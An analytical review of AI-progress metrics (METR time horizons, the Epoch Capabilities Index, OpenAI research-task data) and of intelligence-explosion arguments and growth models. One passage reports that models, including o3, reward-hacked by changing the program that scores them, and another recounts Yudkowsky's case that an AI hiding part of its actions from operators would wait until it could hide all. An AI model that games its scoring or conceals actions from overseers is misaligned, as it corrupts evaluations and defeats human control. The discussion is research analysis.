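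These dates assume a constant doubling time. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect it to shrink, because an AI that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The horizon then reaches a work-year after 21 months instead of 28, and becomes infinite after 40. A commenter on Todd's essay objected that learning to complete tasks of several weeks doesn't make junior programmers able to lead a project lasting years.

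Nobody knows what horizon would amount to human-level AI. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need little background, while employees rely on what they have learned over months on the job. The tasks also mostly involve software, so even an infinite horizon would not show that AI could run a hospital ward. *METR Time Horizons* guesses that a six-month horizon would let AI companies do research about twice as fast. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in November 2026, when the horizon was about a week, METR estimated that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If both that estimate and the one-week horizon are roughly right, the doubling came at a horizon about 26 times shorter than guessed.

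### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks saturate too quickly to track AI progress for long, so the ECI combines 37 of them, according to Todd. Such an index can compare models that took different tests, as long as enough other models took both. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a mathematics index built in this way, in which the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

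P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A computer finds the values of θ, d and a that best fit all the results together. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. It gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026.

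Epoch AI estimates that the most capable AI systems have gained 14 points a year on its index since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's own index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to METR figures in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

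The ECI and the time horizon show similar rates of progress. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a rise of five ECI points has accompanied about one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 14 points a year implies a doubling about every 4.3 months. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the five-point rule comes from the same models.

No ECI score is known to equal human ability either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Going from 150 to 160 may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from 140 to 150, so a straight line on the chart does not prove that ability grows steadily.

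### Is progress speeding up?

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether a straight line or an accelerating curve better predicts AI progress on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a test of machine learning problems. A straight line for the logarithm of the horizon means that the horizon has a constant doubling time.

The researchers compared eight curves. The slowest was a straight line, y = a + bt, and the fastest was a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀. They fitted each curve to the early data only, measured how well it predicted the following months, then added one more result and repeated this. They gave the most weight to errors over six months. This is a fairer test than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve can match the past closely and still predict badly.

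Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Only WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows five attempts and no outside tools, or because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

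Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the test can't show whether progress sped up once in 2024 or keeps accelerating. If extended into the future, the second line gives steady progress, while the hyperbola, one of the accelerating curves, reaches a singularity on a particular date. The three measures that accelerated also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

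### Problems with the longest horizons

The time horizons of the newest models depend on very few tasks. When Todd wrote, METR's longest task took people 30 hours, and METR considers results above 16 hours on that set unreliable. The November set includes much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human completion times are estimates.

Models can also cheat, for example by changing the program that scores them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documented this in several models, including o3. METR has so few long tasks that the horizon can depend noticeably on whether it catches such attempts and counts them as failures.

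A model's time horizon also depends on the success rate required. Todd reports that Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours but an 80% horizon of one hour. For GPT-5, the 50% horizon was about 5.5 times the 80% horizon. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noted that the two horizons used to rise together, and that some METR staff suspected measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. Todd said he would take an 80% horizon of six hours for Mythos Preview as a sign of acceleration. It reached about three hours, which was still three times the figure for Opus 4.6.

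Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls a 50% success rate a low bar and points out that there are no data for 95% or 99%. With Todd's figures for Opus 4.6, b in METR's formula is about 0.53, which implies a 95% horizon of three minutes and a 99% horizon of eight seconds. These figures come from extending the curve far beyond the data, and a few broken tasks could produce them. But a company that needs 99% reliability can't conclude from a 50% horizon of 14 hours that it can hand over a day's work.

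### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Critics also object that METR's tasks are unlike real work, which is the theme of Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Data from inside AI companies now allow a comparison with real work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), the success rate of the company's agents on researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

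The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

Naam compared such data with the benchmark trends. He found that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His estimates of the benchmark horizon, based on ECI scores, were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. He read the Google figure from a chart released with Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

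OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. If tasks of two to four hours count as 2.8 hours and those of four to eight as 5.7, METR's formula gives these horizons:

| OpenAI research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 min | about 2 h 15 min |
| 80% horizon | about 13 min | about 16 min |

The 80% horizon barely rose, which supports Naam. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. Two success rates can't determine a curve well, particularly for tasks much shorter than two hours, and Naam's figure includes an upward adjustment that this calculation lacks.

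The two horizons could diverge because some failures don't depend on a task's length. If 15% of requests are ambiguous or impossible, no model can succeed more than 85% of the time, and the 80% horizon stays short however capable the model is. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for unclear requests and faulty tools, and he says the uncertainty does not change his conclusions much.

Part of the 33-fold gap may also come from METR's choice of programmers. METR measures task length by how long generally skilled programmers take, and Naam notes that specialists in a field might be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as three hours might then take an OpenAI researcher about 20 minutes. A tenfold difference in speed would reduce the gap to about 3.3-fold. Naam's benchmark figure is also an estimate from ECI scores, and it is several hours longer than the three hours METR measured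 for Mythos Preview.

For forecasting, the growth of the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons matters more than its size. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would delay every date by about 20 months at four months per doubling. If real-work horizons grow more slowly, the delay keeps getting longer. OpenAI's figures cover only seven months, but they suggest that the gap is growing at 80% success and nearly steady at 50%.

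### Work that needs judgment

METR tried to measure less tidy work in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one new task, models had to design evaluations that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

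AI systems are improving at designing evaluations. METR rated the best designs from models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those from newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". These ratings aren't measured in hours, so they can't be added to the time-horizon chart.

Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested six models on tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the institute's standard for an employee.

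The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. METR has only a few of these tasks, and people have to grade the results. Until there are more, the doubling times apply to work that a computer can check, and forecasters have to guess how far models lag on other work.

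## Arguments about whether self-improvement would be fast

People did most of the research behind the trends in time horizons and capability scores, so extending those trends does not show how fast AI would improve if it did the research itself. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers were arguing about that speed long before anyone could measure it. Much of their disagreement is about whether each gain in a system's intelligence brings a proportionate gain in its ability to build better systems.

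### Good's argument and Chalmers's reconstruction

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. His argument takes up a single paragraph. In numbered steps, it is:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
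3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Each of those machines can design a better one in turn.
5. So there will be an intelligence explosion, and machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

Good went straight from the third step to the explosion, which he thought would "unquestionably" follow, without stating the fourth. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He added that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

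The fourth step is not enough for an explosion, because each machine could be better than its maker by a smaller and smaller margin. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument to make this gap visible. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His premises are:

1. There will be AI.
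2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise applies only if no war, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people could eventually copy, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he argued that people can usually extend a method that works. If machine learning produces a human-level system, a better learning algorithm or more training should produce a more capable one.

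The third premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the previous one (5%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence levels off about 21% above the starting point. Good's fourth step is true in both cases, because every machine is better than its maker, but only the first case is an explosion.

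Chalmers supported the thesis with one example. He suggested that Alan Turing's capacity for design exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount, yet Turing designed a computer where an average person would have designed nothing important. In 2012 Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on this thesis.

His conclusion is also weaker than many summaries suggest. By "soon after" he meant within decades, though he thought years would not be unreasonable, so the argument on its own is compatible with a slow takeoff. A faster one requires a further assumption about speed. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky assumed that each doubling of computing speed takes two years of research work, and that AI systems running on those computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think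 twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. Together the doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, after which speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete. The sum also leaves out the time needed to build factories and make chips, which would not shrink just because the designers think faster.

### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made speed the main question in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence I improves as

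dI/dt = O / R

where O is optimization power, the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. The formula is true by definition, so it predicts nothing until somebody says how O and R change as the system improves.

| Design effort O | Recalcitrance R | How intelligence grows |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | By the same amount each year |
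| Proportional to I | Proportional to I | By the same amount each year |
| Proportional to I | Constant | Exponentially, with a constant doubling time |
| Proportional to I | Proportional to 1/I | Hyperbolically, reaching infinity on a finite date |

Bostrom used the last case for his most dramatic example. Let people contribute a constant effort c and let the AI contribute an effort equal to its own intelligence. Then

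dI/dt = k·(c + I)·I

Suppose people working alone would double an AI's intelligence every 18 months. Measured from the "crossover", when the AI contributes as much to its improvement as they do, its intelligence would double in seven and a half months, reach a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and then become infinite at month 18. No real system would do this, but the example shows how much of the growth could come in the last few weeks.

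Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days, according to AI Impacts. According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on his book, he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

His evidence that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises was Moore's law combined with advances in software. If capability doubles every 18 months while the effort behind it stays roughly constant, each further unit of improvement must take less effort. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

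That correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than it appears to, because he measured recalcitrance per unit of improvement, not per doubling. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years, so the effort per added transistor still fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Bostrom's argument fails only if intelligence grows much more slowly than the number of transistors, as Thorstad also argues. Transistor counts on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

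Bostrom also suggested that an AI could improve quickly by reading far more text, by running on more hardware, or through a single clever insight. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* objected that developers had probably already used up the first two, and that each could happen only once. The third is possible, but Bostrom gave no evidence that such an insight exists.

### One project or the whole economy

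If self-improvement does accelerate, it could happen inside one project that leaves everyone else behind, or across thousands of firms at once. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is their word for a sudden takeoff.

Yudkowsky thought that a few insights could produce an AI able to redesign itself. People can improve their tools and institutions, but they cannot redesign their own brains. An AI that could redesign itself would get better at doing so with each revision. A single system might therefore go from unimpressive to more powerful than the rest of the world within weeks or even hours.

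Hanson argued from economic history that most innovation consists of many small improvements made by many people, and that a firm that makes one soon sells it or sees others copy it. The book of the debate, by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, opens with his example of an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its own tools to build better tools, and so on. He compared it with the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who worked on much the same idea in the 1960s. Engelbart's inventions spread throughout the computer industry, but his laboratory did not outgrow the industry.

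Hanson instead expected people to learn to emulate human brains in software and copy the emulations cheaply, which would quickly transform the labour market and the whole economy. He accepted that progress might accelerate enormously, but not that the gains would stay with the system that made them. If he is right, Good's explosion could still happen, but no single project would control it. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), agreed that any superintelligence would arrive in this gradual, decentralised way, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. Caplan saw little use in ever-smarter minds that can only imagine things, because he thought observation was a better way to learn about the world.

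Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how AI would develop. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation, which makes Hanson's scenario less relevant than it was in 2008, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the view he defended against Hanson had implied. On the question of concentration, events have so far been closer to Hanson's view, since several companies have models of similar ability and all of them need enormous amounts of hardware. That could change if somebody found a very different way to build AI. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) takes up the old scenario in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that becomes superintelligent within weeks. Because this scenario depends on a future breakthrough, the present similarity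 between companies is not strong evidence against it.

### Christiano's "slow" takeoff

Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate with a 2018 essay. His test for a slow takeoff, given there, is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. He expected AI that could make the economy grow by 50% a year to arrive years before AI that could make it grow by 100%.

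*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses simple arithmetic to show how fast this is. Suppose AI can do anything people do, so that total output is the sum of human and AI output. Human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
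| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output almost exactly doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make it more than double. It then doubles again in the fifth year. The takeoff therefore barely counts as slow, even though AI output grows from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. If AI output more than tripled each year, the takeoff would count as fast.

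A slow takeoff can also start earlier, because weaker AI systems transform the economy before the strongest ones exist. The word "slow" will probably make people think of later dates and smaller effects, so *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead of "slow" and "fast".

Christiano mainly argues that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. The worse version would also improve itself, only more slowly. He denies that self-improvement would start suddenly, from a world that AI had barely changed, but he does not deny the proportionality thesis.

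In a written discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky argued that similar technology need not have similar effects. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. An AI that can hide only 95% of its actions from its operators has reason to wait to act until it can hide all of them. And an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little, because most of the delay comes from regulators. Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay on trend until AI suddenly kills everyone, so he argues that world output will not double in any four-year period before then.

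Christiano replies to the chimpanzee example that evolution selected animals for reproducing, not for being useful, so a large jump in usefulness was a side effect. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects them to find and sell the intermediate stages. Yudkowsky answers that evolution still shows that a small design change can produce a much more general mind, whatever the designer was aiming for. One example is enough to prove that such a jump is possible, but not to show how likely developers are to come across one.

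The evidence since 2018 is mixed. AI has improved fairly smoothly on broad measures such as the ECI, which fits Christiano's view that intermediate systems would come first. But those systems have not yet had a large effect on GDP, which fits Yudkowsky's view that slow adoption would keep growth on trend. Neither a four-year nor a one-year doubling has happened, so Christiano's test is still unresolved.

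### Diminishing returns

Thorstad argues against the proportionality thesis. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful concept and that machines may approach the human level. But he doubts that their intelligence would then grow fast enough for long enough to become orders of magnitude greater than people's.

His main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it yielded fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields slowed by 15%. Researchers had already made the easier discoveries. An AI doing research would face the same remaining problems as human researchers, even if it worked faster and remembered more.

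Bottlenecks are a second reason self-improvement might not be fast. If AI speeds up nine tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Mining materials, generating energy and building chip factories are plausible candidates for that last tenth.

Thorstad also warns against assuming that past growth will continue. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. But fertility fell, and Thorstad cites a United Nations forecast that population will level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

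He finds Chalmers's Turing example much too weak to outweigh all this. It concerns a single moment at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns would stay high through dozens of generations. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing, but they did not design computers.

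Part of the case against rapid growth depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, because the same growth can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Thorstad cites findings that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. Chess ratings, however, are logarithmic. Each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had noted the same difficulty with his own argument for rapid growth. If it works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one.

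Defenders can also accept that ideas get harder to find. Moore's law continued for decades because research effort grew fast enough to compensate, and in an intelligence explosion the AI systems would supply the extra effort. Economists use growth models to study whether that effort would grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

An explosion also needn't last as long as Thorstad requires. Chalmers pointed out that proportionality only has to last for enough generations to reach superintelligence. On weaker definitions of an intelligence explosion, such as several years of AI progress in one year, a short burst would be enough, even if diminishing returns then ended it. Thorstad has good grounds for saying that nobody has shown that the growth premise holds over many orders of magnitude, but his evidence does not rule out a large but limited acceleration.

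### Intelligence and its environment

The AI researcher François Chollet objected to an earlier part of the argument in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He thinks a mind develops through a body, an environment and a culture, and is specialised for the problems they present, so a designer cannot raise intelligence by improving a brain or program alone. He argues that a person with an exceptional brain who grew up without language or schooling would not invent science.

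He also argued that individuals owe most of their abilities to civilisation, through books, tools and the work of other people. Thousands of people help design an AI system, using knowledge that millions more have built up. This exposes a gap in Good's third step. The machine would have to be better at designing machines than the whole research community, and a machine that surpasses any one person might not be.

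Chollet added that science and technology already improve themselves. Scientists use instruments and computers to build better ones, and there are far more scientists than a century ago. Yet he thinks progress has been roughly steady, because problems get harder and larger groups are more difficult to coordinate. This part of his objection disputes proportionality, as Thorstad's does, and the same replies apply.

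The obvious reply to his claim about environment is that the design of the brain matters a great deal even when the surroundings are similar. A chimpanzee raised in a human home, with people talking to it every day, does not learn to do science. An AI system would also start with a culture. It can learn from most of what people have written, and its developers can run many copies that work together, so it would not have to compete with the research community as a single mind.

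Chalmers had anticipated the complaint that intelligence is not one thing. His argument also works with any capacity that helps to increase itself, such as the ability to write programs. But it then establishes an explosion only in that capacity, and Chalmers left open how far others, such as the ability to do science or wage war, would rise with it. Chollet's objection thus leaves room for an explosion in a narrow set of skills, most plausibly those that an AI can practise and test on a computer. There is less reason to expect one in skills that have to be learned through slow contact with the world.

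### Slow adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the products built with them and from how people use those products. Methods can improve quickly while use spreads slowly, because organisations have to change how they work and because mistakes in fields like medicine can do serious harm. Electric motors took about forty years to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign buildings and production around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

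Good's numbered steps can all be true even if these critics are right, because they are objecting to a later assumption, that a superintelligent system would immediately transform the world outside the laboratory. The strongest reply is that AI companies can adopt AI more quickly than almost anyone. They don't need a regulator's permission to let a model write code or run experiments, so AI research could accelerate years before hospitals or law firms change.

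Narayanan and Kapoor also question how far AI can exceed human ability in some areas. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, because much of what happens is unpredictable. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, which is some evidence against this prediction, though one tournament does not show a large advantage. If such limits exist, a system could become far better at designing AI without becoming far better at predicting or controlling events.

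The economist Noah Smith instead concludes from the history of technology that an economy can change slowly as a whole while particular industries change almost at once. He cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines, which found that productivity rose rapidly wherever adoption first became worthwhile, and the change there was soon complete.

### Whether the danger depends on an explosion

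Many people argue about takeoff speed because they fear losing control of AI. Thorstad thinks rejecting rapid growth weakens the case for that fear. Slower progress gives competing projects and governments more time to respond, makes it less likely that one system will gain overwhelming power, and puts the threat further into the future, when people may know better how to prevent it. Anyone who argues that AI could destroy humanity without an intelligence explosion has to explain how a less powerful system would do so.

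In November 2026 Smith questioned whether the dangers people fear require an intelligence explosion. He disputes none of Good's premises, but argues that a system much more capable than people would be dangerous whether its last improvements took two weeks or five years. AI went from being unable to add numbers reliably to apparently solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years, and most people in the debate do not count this as an explosion. If progress continues at the current rate, he expects AI to surpass people in most areas within a fairly small number of years.

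Smith's own argument, though, implies that a government deciding whether to slow AI development or stop it would need to know which kind of progress to expect. He thinks that slowing development might give safety researchers time to catch up if progress is steady, but that an explosion would leave them behind almost immediately, so a slowdown would only postpone the explosion by a few years.

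## Growth models of self-improving AI research

Once AI does AI research, better AI speeds up the research by adding to the supply of research labour, but each further improvement is harder to find than the last, which slows it down. Several researchers have tried to work out which effect would be stronger by adapting the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of research, in which ideas get harder to find.

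### The core model

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning everything other than chips that makes AI better, such as algorithms, training methods and data. Software doubles when a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, or when some other improvement helps research just as much. Let L be the amount of research labour. In Jones's model, software grows at the rate

g = k · L^λ · S^(−β)

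where k is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers working at the same time rarely make progress twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down as S rises. But if AI supplies all the labour and the number of chips stays fixed, L is proportional to S, and the growth rate becomes

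g = k′ · S^(λ−β)

Growth then speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

The ratio r is also roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less than twice as much work as the last, with twice the AI workforce to do it, so it takes less time.

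If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last when λ is 0.6, and 1.07 times as long when λ is 0.4.

| Total improvement in software | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 month | 1 month |
| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 7.5 months | 14 months |
| 1,000,000-fold (20 doublings) | 11 months | 3.5 years |
| 1,000,000,000-fold (30 doublings) | 13 months | 8 years |
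| Unlimited | 15 months | never |

The 15 months are the sum of the infinite series 1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + …, which equals 1/(1 − 0.933). When r is below 1, progress keeps slowing down, but software still improves a thousandfold in little more than a year.

Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, is an extreme case of this model. It requires λ = 1 and β = 0, so researchers would never duplicate each other's work and ideas would never get harder to find.

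### Why growth would not become infinite

Software cannot improve without limit on a fixed number of chips. For example, no program will ever let a pocket calculator do the work of a human expert. As software approaches the best that the chips can run, further research improves it less and less, so r falls towards zero and growth slows down.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects literally infinite growth. He compares the model to exponential growth in biology, which often accurately describes the start of a process, before some limit flattens the curve. If the limit for software is a million times the starting level, the model could still be roughly right for many doublings.

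Ord also shows that the 15-month date depends on the choice of formula. Growth can become infinite by some date only if the time an AI system needs to produce its successor shrinks towards zero. If that time can never fall below a week, for example, growth cannot become infinite by any date, however large the gain from each new system. Other equations, such as dS/dt = S · log S, give growth that keeps accelerating without becoming infinite by any date. Jones's formula leaves out such cases, because any r above 1 makes growth infinite by some date. An r above 1 is therefore better evidence that progress would accelerate than of when the acceleration would peak.

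### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over, using data on human researchers. If research labour grows at a steady rate n and software also improves at a steady rate g, the extra labour must exactly offset the extra difficulty. That means λ · n = β · g, so

r = λ/β = g/n

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected estimates of this kind in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Most come from Epoch AI. Eth and Davidson consider the estimate for image recognition the most relevant. In that field, the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field.

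| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. Algorithms for large problems became about 28% more efficient per year in the median case, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4.

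Eth and Davidson think these figures are too low for modern AI, because most of them measure only the savings in computing power. Software research also gives AI new abilities, and techniques applied after the main training run improve it further. Each of these could raise r by up to a factor of two, so Eth and Davidson first estimate a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and could look for easy improvements at each new scale. With a fixed number of chips, those opportunities would disappear.

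The final range includes values well below and well above 1. Eth and Davidson still consider a software intelligence explosion, one that happens without more chips, "at least decently likely". They calculate that if r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. They guess this is similar to AI's current yearly improvement from software and computing power combined.

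Thorstad's objection that good ideas become harder to find implies that β is above zero, but not that r is below 1. The research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times. Dividing the second number of doublings by the first gives an r of about 5. In the economy as a whole, however, research effort has grown faster than income per person, which suggests that r is below 1. The objection is therefore strong only if AI software stops resembling chips and comes to resemble the rest of the economy.

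### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Knowing that r is above 1 is not enough to predict how far an explosion would go. Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated one in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. Their simulation begins when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The number of chips stays fixed from then on, and r falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit of what software can do.

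They ran the model many times, each time drawing the inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel labour (how many times the pace doubles if labour doubles) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

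The speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour because researchers get in each other's way and must share chips for experiments. Davidson and Houlden's formula gives a 15-fold speed-up, and surveys of AI researchers imply one between 10-fold and 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower middle value of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

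Their central estimate of r starts from the 1.4 for image recognition. They double it to 2.8 because a better-trained model is also a more capable researcher, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer move to larger scales, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen by 2030. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps would give about 0.6. Whether the central estimate is above or below 1 therefore depends on how much research a more capable model can do, which they estimate from small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

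The simulations gave these probabilities:

| Amount of AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more computing power. Their simulation has no growth in computing power, so making three years of overall progress in one year requires six years of software progress. Software must therefore improve six times as fast as it has recently, on average.

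The immediate speed-up could explain the one-year results almost by itself. Its assumed range runs from 2 to 32, with equal probability for each doubling, so it has a 60% chance of exceeding 6 and a 17% chance of exceeding 20. Those are the constant speed-ups needed to fit three and ten years of progress into one year. In the simulation, those outcomes have probabilities of 57% and 18%. The match is this close partly by luck, because runs in which progress speeds up further offset runs in which it slows down or reaches the limit. Feedback matters more over shorter periods. Fitting three years of progress into four months would require a constant speed-up of 18. The chance of an immediate speed-up that large is only about 21%, but the outcome has a probability of about 40% in the simulation.

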